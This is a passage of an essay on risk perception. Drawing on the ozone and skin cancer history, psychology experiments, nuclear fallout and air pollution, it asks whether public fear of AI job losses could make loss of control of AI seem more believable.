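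In May 1987, while governments were negotiating the treaty, the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, suggested to a Cabinet council that the government might urge people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream as an alternative to curbing CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, environmental groups called for his resignation and named the idea the "Ray-Ban Plan". A White House official said it was not a serious option. Hodel's spokesman replied that the secretary only wanted the president to have several options.

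Hodel's idea follows naturally from treating ozone loss as a skin cancer problem, because people can avoid much of the risk of skin cancer by wearing a hat. To answer him, environmentalists had to talk about harms that a hat would not prevent. "Animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses," said David Doniger of NRDC. Skin cancer had helped to make the danger personal, but it also allowed a politician to propose a personal remedy that would not have prevented the catastrophe.

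The row is good evidence of what politicians and campaigners thought the public would find ridiculous, but weaker evidence of what the public believed. A person could laugh at Hodel because he ignored the harm to fish, or because it sounded absurd to stay out of the sun for ever so that factories could keep making refrigerants.

### Could the treaty have come without the fear?

Skin cancer affected the American negotiating position largely through estimates of how many deaths regulation would avoid. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified government records, has released a cost-benefit analysis that President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers produced in May 1987. The economists, who were initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20 per cent would avoid about 992,900 deaths in the United States. A further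 30 per cent cut would avoid another 78,700. They put the benefits of the freeze and the first cut at about 100 times the cost.

The economists left out nonfatal cancers, cataracts and every benefit unrelated to health, such as protecting harvests and plankton. A Cabinet member could accept their calculation without fearing skin cancer or believing that ozone loss would damage fisheries. In this case, the risk of skin cancer justified action against the wider catastrophe without making that catastrophe more believable.

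The effect of public fear is therefore different from the effect of skin cancer itself. The economists would have counted the same deaths even if Americans had not worried about the sun. But if UV-B had caused no cancer, the benefits they calculated would have almost vanished, and the case would have had to rest on losses of crops and plankton, which were much harder to estimate.

Fear of skin cancer may have persuaded Reagan. Time reports that surgeons removed a cancerous growth from his nose three months after the discovery of the ozone hole. In Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth*, Eileen Claussen, an official at the time, recalls that his cancer "apparently" captured his imagination. But R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could* gives a rival explanation from an admirer of Reagan, that he simply loved nature. On 18 June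 1987, almost two years after the operation, Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers on ozone. Within a week he had approved every position the State Department wanted. The National Security Archive calls the change something of a mystery, and credits his secretary of state, George Shultz, as well as the economists.

Commercial conditions also favoured a treaty. The State Department expected that if the talks failed, the courts would force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which gave American companies a reason to want an international agreement. By 1987 the major manufacturers had endorsed one. Solomon adds that perhaps 15 companies in the world made CFCs, that the chemicals were never more than 2 per cent of DuPont's business, and that the same companies expected to sell the replacements. These conditions would have existed even if nobody had feared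 skin cancer, but public alarm may have strengthened the companies' interest in a treaty. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes how manufacturers at first disputed the science, then gave up partly because the public was so worried.

The scientific evidence explains the timing better than fear does. People had heard the warning about skin cancer in 1974, and it was much the same in 1984. Then, in 1985, British scientists found the hole. Mario Molina, whose chemistry had started the controversy, told the symposium covered by Science News that public action had been far from certain in the mid-1980s, and that the hole provided a "smoking gun". Ungar's earlier paper, *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), also gives events a large role. In its account, the public ignores scientists' claims about warming until the drought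 of 1988 causes a scare, then loses interest as the drought recedes. But a dramatic event can't explain why Americans used less CFC propellant in the mid-1970s, because there hadn't been one.

Solomon, Shanklin and Pongiglione all agree that the small sacrifice helps explain why people acted, and the figures for CFC-12 support them. But neither the small sacrifice nor the link to cancer was enough by itself. Solomon says people moved away from spray cans in the United States and a few other countries, but not in most of Europe. Roll-on deodorant was presumably no harder to use there, and Europeans could get skin cancer too.

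Countries could probably have agreed on some treaty without widespread fear of skin cancer. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed the second round of cuts, and European governments joined the agreement even though most of their citizens had never given up spray cans. The fear probably mattered more in the 1970s, when the evidence was thin and shoppers had to decide whether to trust it. If so, it helped bring about the American ban of 1978 and helped make the United States willing to press for more. This is a reasonable reading of the order of events, but no poll or experiment confirms it.

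Premise 3 has weaker support, because the ozone case doesn't let us separate the effect of the shared mechanism from the effect of the dread of cancer. People might have believed the warning because they understood how ultraviolet light would reach their skin, or equally because they had heard spray cans linked to cancer. To tell these apart, we would need a danger that people thought worked like ozone loss but that did not cause skin cancer.

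### The hole that people thought was heating the planet

Global warming comes close to being such a danger, because many people wrongly thought that sunlight coming through the ozone hole was heating the planet.

Willett Kempton's *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* describes some of the earliest interviews on the subject, long conversations with 14 Americans, most of them in one New Jersey township. The most common mistake was to treat warming as a kind of ozone loss, or as an effect of it. The interviewers gave one man, John, a short talk on global warming that mentioned the greenhouse effect about eight times and ozone once, to say that they would not be discussing it. When they then asked him about cars that did not cause the greenhouse effect, he replied that companies had already changed petrol to "cut down the ozone effect". Kempton concludes that people fitted the new danger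 into the closest model they had.

The mistake is easy to make. Both dangers involve invisible gases high in the air, and *Misconception Monday*, from the American science education group NCSE, acknowledges that a hole letting in heat seems like a "no-brainer". The public had also heard about ozone loss roughly a decade earlier.

Later studies found the same confusion among larger and better-educated groups. *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change* (Bostrom, 1994) found that people blamed spray cans for warming and expected it to cause skin cancer. *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Read, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) used a questionnaire based on the interviews and found similar results in two groups of well-educated people who happened to be available. *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues, 2010) repeated a 1992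 Pittsburgh survey in 2009 and found that few people still named ozone loss as a cause of warming.

National surveys had different results. In the 2010 Yale survey, from which Skeptical Science took its figure of 73 per cent, large majorities blamed the ozone hole and spray cans. In Spain, the share who agreed that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole rose from 59 per cent in 2000 to 71.1 per cent in 2013, when interviewers questioned 1,300 people at their doors. These results may not conflict with those of Reynolds and colleagues, whose sample was unusually educated. It is also easier to agree with a cause that an interviewer suggests than to think of it unprompted.

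This false link led some people to fear skin cancer from climate change. Many Spaniards named cancer as the main threat to health from climate change. In *Making the links*, a study of 22 Canadians, half brought up the ozone hole when asked about global environmental change. Five of the 22 mentioned sunburn, cancer or UV among the effects on health, as many as mentioned heat.

It is harder to say whether the false link made people readier to believe in warming. Bostrom's respondents confused warming with ozone loss and thought it both bad and highly likely, but the confusion and the belief may have been unrelated. Kempton found that Americans were ready to blame people for strange weather on almost any ground, so they did not need to know about the ozone hole to believe that humans could spoil the climate. One man blamed atomic bomb tests, and three people blamed space launches.

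The Yale survey suggests that the link was not enough to make people believe in warming. *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010) reports that 63 per cent of Americans believed warming was happening. If 73 per cent thought the ozone hole contributed to it, at least 10 per cent attributed to the ozone hole a warming they doubted or denied.

Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, came closest to measuring the effect. They expected that concern about the ozone hole might transfer to climate change in people who thought the two were the same thing. In 2017 they asked 1,820 Americans whether the ozone hole was a major cause of global warming, on a five-step scale from "false" to "true". For each step towards "true", people were about 4 percentage points more likely to be concerned about climate change, after adjusting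 for politics, knowledge and other beliefs. They were also about 2 points more likely to support cutting carbon emissions, but that difference could be due to chance. Blaming pollution in general was associated with larger increases, of about 6 points in both concern and support.

We would see roughly this pattern whether or not worry about one danger made people slightly more worried about another they thought was linked to it. Fleming and colleagues point out that the same environmental values may lead people to worry about climate change, support policies against it and blame every kind of environmental damage for it. Liberals in their surveys knew more about climate change than conservatives did, yet were more likely to blame ozone. The survey measured concern and policy support, so it is at best indirect evidence about belief.

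Ungar's contrast is also a problem for premise 3. By Ungar's account, climate change never became a hot crisis. Yet through the 1990s and 2000s, much of the public thought it came from the same ozone hole and sunlight as skin cancer. If seeing a shared mechanism were enough to make a distant catastrophe feel immediate, people should have been much more alarmed by warming than they were. A perceived mechanism may still help, but it can't have helped much in this case.

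Confusing ozone loss with warming led people to the wrong remedies. Kempton's interviewees wanted to get rid of spray cans, about a decade after the United States had removed CFCs from most of them. Few connected the greenhouse effect with burning fuel, though they understood the connection easily once somebody explained it. Twenty years later, according to NewEnergyNews's (2010) summary of the Yale survey, people still believed that one workable solution to warming was to stop punching holes in the ozone layer. Someone who believes this and has already switched to roll-on deodorant may reasonably feel they have done their part, even if they drive to work every day.

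Fleming and colleagues worry that correcting the mistake could also do harm, because some people who learn to separate greenhouse gases from other environmental problems may become less willing to support climate policy. Their data can't show whether this would happen, but the Pittsburgh surveys are mildly reassuring. Educated people there largely stopped naming ozone as a cause of warming between 1992 and 2009, while climate change was becoming a much bigger political issue.

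## How belief can pass between dangers that share no mechanism

Skin cancer and ozone loss share a mechanism, so we can't tell from their history whether belief would have spread from one to the other without it. The argument from ozone to AI is valid only with premise 3*, that fear of a felt harm makes a catastrophic harm more believable *only if* the two harms share a mechanism. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by upsetting people about one danger and then asking them about others.

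### One death and many estimates

The best-known test is *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. In the first experiment, 72 people read a short newspaper-style account of one death, such as a fatal stabbing, and then estimated how many people die from each of many causes. Reading about the death raised the estimates by 74 per cent overall.

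Johnson and Tversky found that reading a story about a death raised people's estimates of similar risks no more than their estimates of dissimilar ones. They had expected the effect to depend on similarity, so that a story about a stabbing would raise estimates of homicide the most and estimates of deaths in floods hardly at all. They designed Experiment 2 to make this pattern more likely to appear, but estimates again rose regardless of similarity.

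The last two experiments suggest why. In Experiment 3, the story was sad but nobody died in it, and people's estimates of deadly risks still went up. In Experiment 4, the story was happy, and the estimates fell by a comparable amount. Neither story mentioned how people die, so Johnson and Tversky attributed the changes to mood.

If a story about a stabbing can make people think that floods kill more often, one danger can affect belief in another without sharing its mechanism. A shared mechanism made no difference in these experiments. If mood were the only way for belief to spread, the different mechanisms of job loss and loss of control of AI would give us no reason to expect less spread between them.

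But the people in the experiments already knew that floods kill, and their mood changed only how many deaths they imagined. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control of AI, and a person who thinks it impossible might still think so whatever their mood.

A bad mood also raises every fear together. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a flood will ruin her town and a 1 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI. If bad news about jobs raised both figures by 74 per cent, they would become about 3.5 and 1.7 per cent. She would still think the flood was more likely, she would have learned nothing about either danger, and both figures would probably fall again when her mood improved.

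Later experiments mostly agree with Johnson and Tversky that people in a bad mood give gloomier estimates than people in a good one. Their finding that the rise is the same for every risk has held up less well. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies in which the effect depended on the particular emotion. Sad people gave higher estimates for sad events, and angry people for infuriating ones. So there may be a gradient after all, based on how events feel rather than how they come about. If so, a frightened person would think frightening events more likely, whether or not they involve AI.

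### Dislike of a technology

A feeling about AI itself would affect fewer judgments than a mood would. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, describe affect as a "faint whisper of emotion", a sense that something is good or bad. People often use this feeling to judge a risk because it is quicker than weighing evidence, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic.

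The main evidence comes from what people believe about risks and benefits. Risky activities tend to bring large benefits, since few people would put up with them otherwise. But people tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial, and a technology they like seems both useful and safe. To test whether feeling explains this, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of three technologies. Slovic and colleagues report that people who read that nuclear power had large benefits also judged it less risky, though they had read nothing about its safety. The link between the two judgments was much stronger when people had to answer quickly.

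The same process could carry belief from job loss to loss of control. A man who reads that AI is putting illustrators out of work may come to dislike AI and then find other bad things about it easier to believe, but he would have no reason to become more afraid of dangers unrelated to AI, such as floods.

The evidence is weak on a point this account depends on. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated Finucane's experiment with larger samples and again found that people who thought a technology risky thought it less beneficial. But telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. News of job losses might do more to make people think AI is risky, because it reports a harm rather than a missing benefit. The experiments can't show whether it would, because they asked about a technology's risk as a whole. Researchers would have to test messages about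 AI to learn whether one of its risks makes another more believable.

Affect may also increase worry without changing belief. Slovic and colleagues note that people feel much the same about a possible lottery win whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. They use this to explain why fear of nuclear power does not fade when people hear how unlikely an accident is. A person could therefore dread loss of control while still thinking it very unlikely, which is roughly what polls on AI catastrophe have found.

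### Examples that come to mind

People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has lost two friends to heart attacks may conclude that heart attacks are common. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) was apparently the first paper to test availability and affect against each other.

In Pachur and colleagues' first study, 33 students in Basel chose which cancer killed more people in Switzerland in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 cancers. The students also rated how dreadful each cancer was and counted the deaths from it among their family, friends and acquaintances. The researchers then compared two rules for predicting the choices, one that picked the cancer with more remembered deaths and one that picked the more dreaded cancer. Where both rules gave an answer, the memory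 rule predicted 74 per cent of the choices and the dread rule 54 per cent, little better than chance.

Dread mattered more when the students said how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer. Memory predicted 60 per cent of their preferences and dread 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So personal examples may matter most when people judge how common a danger is, while feelings may count for more when they decide how much to spend on preventing it.

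The second study asked 85 students about 41 causes of death, from asthma to tornadoes. The students also counted deaths they remembered from the news, novels and films, but these made almost no difference to their estimates. They recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and almost none from their own circle, and their median estimate was that floods killed 15 people a year in Switzerland. They recalled no asthma deaths from the media but a few from their own circle, and their median estimate for asthma was 50. They may have known that the floods on television were in other countries. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that films about rogue machines will make loss of control believable.

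Pachur and colleagues only measured memories and feelings, but Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk*, tried to change both. In an online experiment, 143 Americans judged 11 causes of death. Before each judgment they had to list either two or eight people they knew of who had died that way, and about half the time they also saw a disturbing picture, such as one of a car crash. Asking for eight people instead of two raised the median estimate of yearly deaths from 25,000 to 30,000, and the median amount people would spend to save one life from $40,000 to $50,000. The pictures had no detectable effect on either answer.

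This is weaker evidence against affect than it seems, because the pictures moved people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale and so hardly tested whether strong feelings matter. The evidence for memory has problems too. In about 63 per cent of cases people could not think of anyone, and the request for eight names may have hinted that such deaths were common. Efendić found no significant effect in the cases where people recalled nobody, which counts somewhat against the hint as an explanation. A further analysis, which Efendić treats as tentative, suggested that availability and affect work together, with remembering more deaths making people feel worse and feeling worse raising their estimates.

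Job loss will give many people examples from their own lives. A woman whose brother lost his work as a translator has the kind of memory that counted most in both studies. But it is a memory of job loss, and people in these experiments judged asthma by remembering deaths from asthma, not from some other lung disease. Her brother's case would affect her belief in loss of control only if she saw it as an example of something broader, such as "harm from AI" or "machines doing what nobody thought they could".

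Nobody can recall an acquaintance who died because people lost control of AI, so the most relevant cases are those where people could recall nobody. The two studies disagree about them. Pachur and colleagues found that when students couldn't choose between two risks from memory, their dread helped to predict their choices. Efendić found that the pictures had no effect on judgments when people remembered nobody, but the pictures had barely changed anyone's feelings. Pachur's Swiss result therefore seems the better guide, though it came from a small group of students judging cancers.

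### Fear and anger

Losing work to a machine could make a person afraid, angry or both. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) argued that fearful people judge risks pessimistically because they feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people judge them optimistically because they feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. They found this pattern both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people in whom they had induced these emotions for the experiment. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

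If this applies to AI, the same layoffs could make some people more likely to believe in loss of control and others less likely. A frightened bookkeeper might conclude that events are out of control, while an angry one might blame the managers who bought the software and conclude that people are in charge.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans. Participants compared their own chances with other people's for good events, such as receiving an award, and bad ones, such as developing cancer or having a car stolen. Among people with similar levels of fear and happiness, the angrier ones were more optimistic overall, as Lerner and Keltner had found. But for bad events alone, angrier people and more fearful people were both more pessimistic.

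Those comparisons hold fear constant, but anger and fear usually occur together (their correlation in Lu and colleagues' sample was 0.54). When fear is not held constant, angrier people in the sample were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15). So an angry person picked at random would probably be no more hopeful than anyone else.

The replication measured only people's usual temperament, so it did not retest whether making someone angry changes their judgment. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk* combined 28 experiments in which researchers did induce emotions. The effects differed between emotions, partly as Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts, but they were effects on people's choices, not their beliefs. Car theft is also very different from a disaster for humanity. It is reasonable to expect fear of job loss to make people gloomier about AI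 in general. It is uncertain whether anger over job loss would do the same, but the newer results make it harder to assume that anger would reassure people, because loss of control is a bad event.

### Trust in a forecaster

Mood, dislike and memory can change a belief without giving a person any reason to hold it, but trust can supply a reason. If someone makes two forecasts and the first comes true, listeners have reason to take the second more seriously, even if the two events would have completely different causes. For example, a patient whose doctor correctly diagnosed a rash has some reason to trust that doctor's diagnosis of a cough.

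Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made both kinds of forecast about AI. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. That September he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. He thinks loss of control is one way that could happen.

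Bayes' rule shows how the first forecast could affect belief in the second. Let R mean that the forecaster is reliable about AI:

p(R | jobs forecast comes true) = p(comes true | R) × p(R) ÷ p(comes true)

In an invented example, a listener puts the probability that a forecaster is reliable, p(R), at 50 per cent. She thinks a reliable forecaster's prediction about jobs would come true 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one's 30 per cent of the time. She puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20 per cent if he is reliable and 2 per cent if he is not.

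| Forecast about jobs | Chance that the forecaster is reliable | Chance of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet settled | 50% | 11% |
| Comes true | 73% | 15% |
| Fails | 22% | 6% |

Her belief that people could lose control of AI rises or falls with the job market, although she sees no causal connection between the two. She could reason this way without fearing job loss herself, for example if she were retired.

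The example assumes that forecasting job loss and forecasting loss of control take the same skill, which is only partly true. Both forecasts depend on how capable AI will become and how soon, so mass layoffs would show that Amodei had judged capability well. They would be much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will tend to resist control. A listener who separates the two questions should raise her estimate by less than the table implies.

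She may also doubt his motives. Amodei sells AI, so when he warns that it can do the work of a junior lawyer, he is also claiming that his product works. Polls showing distrust of AI company leaders suggest that many people would suspect him of advertising, and if she does, she may discount both forecasts. Widespread layoffs would be evidence that he had not exaggerated what AI can do, but not that his warnings about its dangers were sincere.

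The forecast about jobs is easier to check than the one about catastrophe, because it has numbers and its longest deadline is 2030. It could fail for reasons unrelated to loss of control. Firms might keep junior staff to train them as future managers, or laid-off workers might quickly find other jobs. Unemployment would then stay low even if AI had become as capable as Amodei expected, but many people would remember only that he had been wrong.

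Lost trust may also be hard to recover. Nakayachi and Nagaya (2016), in *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake*, cite research showing that people lose trust more easily than they regain it. Surveys in Japan found that trust in the people responsible for managing earthquake and nuclear risks fell markedly after the 2011 disaster. The public may forgive a forecaster's false alarm more readily than those officials' failure to prevent harm. But a campaigner who uses job losses to win trust for a warning about catastrophe still takes a real risk, because the warning about jobs could fail first.

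### Whether one worry crowds out another

Each of these routes would let one fear strengthen another, but one fear could also weaken another. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry". *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* explains the idea as a limit on how many bad events people can handle at a time, so when concern about one issue rises, concern about another should fall. If so, fear of unemployment could make people less worried about losing control of AI.

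Local News Matters' *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic* (2021) says that studies after the 2008 financial crash found people more likely to doubt that climate change was real or severe. The parallel to AI is close because people who feared for their livelihoods became less convinced of a larger danger, not just less worried about it. But the crash happened only once, and other events in those years could have increased doubt about climate change.

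In a more detailed test, Nakayachi and Nagaya compared national surveys in Japan from 2008, 2012 and 2015. In each, more than 1,000 adults rated their anxiety about 51 hazards. Between the first two surveys, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Anxiety rose about earthquakes, nuclear accidents and only one other hazard, the national pension plan. It fell for 27 hazards, many related to food, chemicals or medicine, and did not change significantly for the other 21. If fear spread as Johnson and Tversky found, people should have become more anxious about these hazards as well.

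Earthquakes start fires and bring down badly built houses, but people did not become more anxious about house fires or about builders who falsify a building's earthquake resistance. This is a problem for premise 3 as well as for Johnson and Tversky, because an obvious causal connection to the most frightening event in years did not make these dangers more worrying.

The 2015 survey fits the finite pool less well. By then anxiety about earthquakes had fallen to roughly its level before the disaster, and anxiety about nuclear accidents had also dropped a good deal. If worry were a fixed quantity, the 27 other fears that had fallen should have recovered, but only fears of terrorism and plane crashes did. Nakayachi and Nagaya argue that a sudden disaster can push other worries aside, but that nothing equally dramatic happens when fear slowly fades. A simpler possibility is that some of the 27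 worries were declining anyway. The first two surveys were four years apart, which is long enough for people to forget a food scandal, for example.

The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a better chance because they already had surveys under way when it began. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid.

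Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, tracked worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys, news articles and Twitter posts. As people worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A poster by Sisco (2020) reports the same pattern for terrorism, which has no obvious connection to a virus. So attention may be limited even if worry is not.

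Worry about Covid and worry about climate change rose together. Some people thought the two were related, but Sisco and colleagues found that this belief did not fully explain the pattern. We would expect this result if fear can spread without a shared mechanism, but also if hard times made people more anxious about everything, so it can't show that one worry caused the other.

A loss of attention could still matter in the long run. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more important to address. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, who led the work, warns that risks people ignore will seem less dangerous. The surveys during Covid did not show worry falling in this way, but they covered little more than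 a year, and climate change was already familiar to most people. Loss of control of AI is a newer idea, and worry about it may depend more on regular reminders.

Job loss and loss of control may compete for attention less than Covid and climate change did, because news about one danger from AI can remind people of another. Online survey experiments that Fabrizio Gilardi helped run in the United States and the United Kingdom give some support to this, since warnings of an AI catastrophe did not crowd out worry about job losses. But newspapers have limited front-page space, and a government committee that spends its year on retraining schemes may never discuss how to shut down an AI system that resists.

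## Nuclear fallout and air pollution as earlier tests

The history of nuclear fallout and air pollution can show what becomes of a fear over ten or twenty years, which laboratory experiments can't. Fallout and air pollution each share a cause with a much larger danger. Nuclear weapons tests put radioactive strontium into children's bones, while a nuclear war would kill mostly by blast, fire and cold. Burning fuel puts soot into people's lungs and also releases the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. If 3* is right, fear of fallout or dirty air could have made nuclear war or warming more believable only where people thought the mechanisms were the same.

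### Strontium in milk and teeth

A hydrogen bomb that explodes in the open air throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and wind and rain bring it down over the following months and years. The debris includes strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Cows eat it with grass and pass it into their milk, and a growing child's body builds it into bones and teeth. Its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia, and half of it remains after about 29 years.

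In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how alarm over fallout spread in the United States. In 1954 American tests scattered radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, causing illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk, and the Saturday Evening Post ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer".

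In St. Louis, a citizens' committee collected children's shed baby teeth to measure how much strontium the children had absorbed. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, Louise Reiss recruited scores of women who organised "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. Its laboratory did not start work until 1961.

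The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That comparison came too late to affect the test ban, because a child born in 1963 would not have begun losing teeth until about 1969. The physician Eric Reiss did present earlier results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The tooth survey can't have started the fallout scare, which was well under way before its laboratory opened. But it may have helped sustain the scare, because parents who had sent in a tooth were waiting for an answer.

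### The campaign against testing

The best-known American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), launched in 1957. One of its advertisements showed the childcare expert Benjamin Spock frowning at a young girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Women Strike for Peace began in 1961 and quickly drew 50,000 women to protests in 60 cities. At Easter 1962, about 200,000 people joined marches in 13 countries. In September 1963, the US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

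Many campaigners had wanted much more than clean milk. Speakers at SANE's 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden called for an end to the nuclear arms race, which the treaty did not bring. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. That comparison exaggerates the change, because a moratorium had stopped American testing for nearly three of the earlier years. Still, both superpowers kept developing new weapons.

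### Why concern fell after 1963

In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked for the two or three most important problems, 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war and 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

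Boyer took these figures as evidence of apathy, but they measure how people ranked the danger, and people may have gone on believing in it. Surveys found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed remarkably little in the four decades after Hiroshima. When a power failure darkened the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. They evidently still found such a war believable, although only 16 per cent ranked war first that year.

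The end of fallout is only one possible reason for the decline. Relations between the superpowers were improving after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so people had some reason to think war was less likely. Boyer also mentions the government's promotion of nuclear power and the theory of deterrence, which held that each side's weapons would stop the other from using its own. Then the news and the peace movement turned to Vietnam. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted.

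Boyer does give fallout some role in the decline. He argues that once the tests had moved underground and out of the news, the weapons seemed unreal to people who could not see or taste anything connected with them. This is plausible, but the test ban treaty came less than a year after the Cuban crisis, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the relief was about fallout in milk and how much was about war. Vietnam does not explain the earliest part of the decline well, since the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. However, at least one campus group had dropped disarmament for Vietnam by the autumn of 1963.

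Antinuclear activism revived in the late 1970s and grew in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had been testing underground for well over a decade. People could evidently become alarmed about nuclear war even when tests by the two countries were no longer adding strontium to their milk.

### Whether fallout made war more believable

Fallout probably did little to convince Americans that nuclear war could happen, because they had stronger reasons to believe it. They knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their children practised air-raid drills at school, and in 1961 President Kennedy went on television to urge a national shelter programme. His administration then distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

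It is easier to show that fallout made testing unpopular than that it made war seem real. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on tests. But Boyer notes that opposition sometimes fell when tension with the Soviet Union rose, and grew when it eased. If people had opposed the tests mainly because fallout made war seem real, we would expect opposition to be strongest during a crisis. They may instead have worried about fallout in milk until war seemed close, and then cared more about having better weapons.

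Fallout may still have changed how people pictured a war. In the novel and film *On the Beach*, a nuclear war is over and the last Australians are waiting for its radioactivity to reach them. The American civil defence director complained to the Cabinet in 1959 that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness". Anyone who had read about radioactive rain in Chicago already knew that a bomb could harm people thousands of miles away, so they had less reason to dismiss the plot.

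But this is the kind of influence that 3* allows. A nuclear war would also produce fallout, so the two harms partly share a mechanism, and people in the 1950s knew it. Even if fear of contaminated milk made the end of the world more believable, it would not show that belief in one harm can strengthen belief in another with an entirely different mechanism.

### Soot and carbon dioxide

Air pollution and global warming are easier to tell apart. Burning coal, oil or wood releases both fine particles and carbon dioxide. People breathe in the particles, which contribute to lung disease, heart attacks and strokes. Most of the particles fall or wash out of the air within days or weeks. Carbon dioxide doesn't directly harm people at outdoor concentrations, but much of it stays in the air for centuries and traps heat. A good filter on a power station removes nearly all the soot but lets the carbon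 dioxide through. Some particles also reflect sunlight and cool the planet, so cleaning the air can slightly increase warming.

Campaigners have often presented climate change as a health problem, hoping to make it feel closer. *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts* (Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues, 2018) starts by observing that Americans tend to see warming as a distant threat. The phrase "health impacts" covers harms that warming causes, such as heatwaves and the spread of disease, much as ozone loss causes skin cancer. It also covers illness from soot, which only shares a source with warming and is therefore the better comparison for job loss and loss of control of AI.

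In December 2010, researchers gave 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change and asked them to click on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The 400 people who read about health responded with the most hope and the least anger, although the differences in hope were only marginally significant. The article about national security angered many people who already doubted climate change. Of those who read about health, 57 per cent responded hopefully to a sentence about redesigning cities for walking and cycling. A person could welcome safer cycling without believing that the planet is warming, and the researchers measured emotions, so their results don't show whether anyone's belief changed.

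In a later experiment, researchers showed 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of randomly assembled messages and asked which would make them more likely to support climate policies. Health messages did well in every country except Germany, where the result was uncertain. Environmental messages did well in all five countries, and economic messages had no clear effect in any.

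The same experiment gives little support to the idea that a danger must feel personal. People in Germany, India and the United Kingdom were less likely to choose a message saying that climate change would affect "you personally". People in every country in the experiment except the United States were more likely to choose messages about effects on the whole world. Everyone had to pick one of two messages, so the experiment shows which they preferred, but not how much either increased their support.

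Larger claims followed a trial of more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa in autumn 2025. The headline of Mail & Guardian's *Study: Linking climate change to health doubles support for public action* (2026) suggests an enormous effect. ThePrint reported more modestly that health messages were "twice as likely" to shift attitudes towards climate policy, which could mean much less than a doubling of support. If half of the health messages shifted opinion and only a quarter of the others did, health messages would be twice as likely to work, even if each successful one raised support by only one percentage point.

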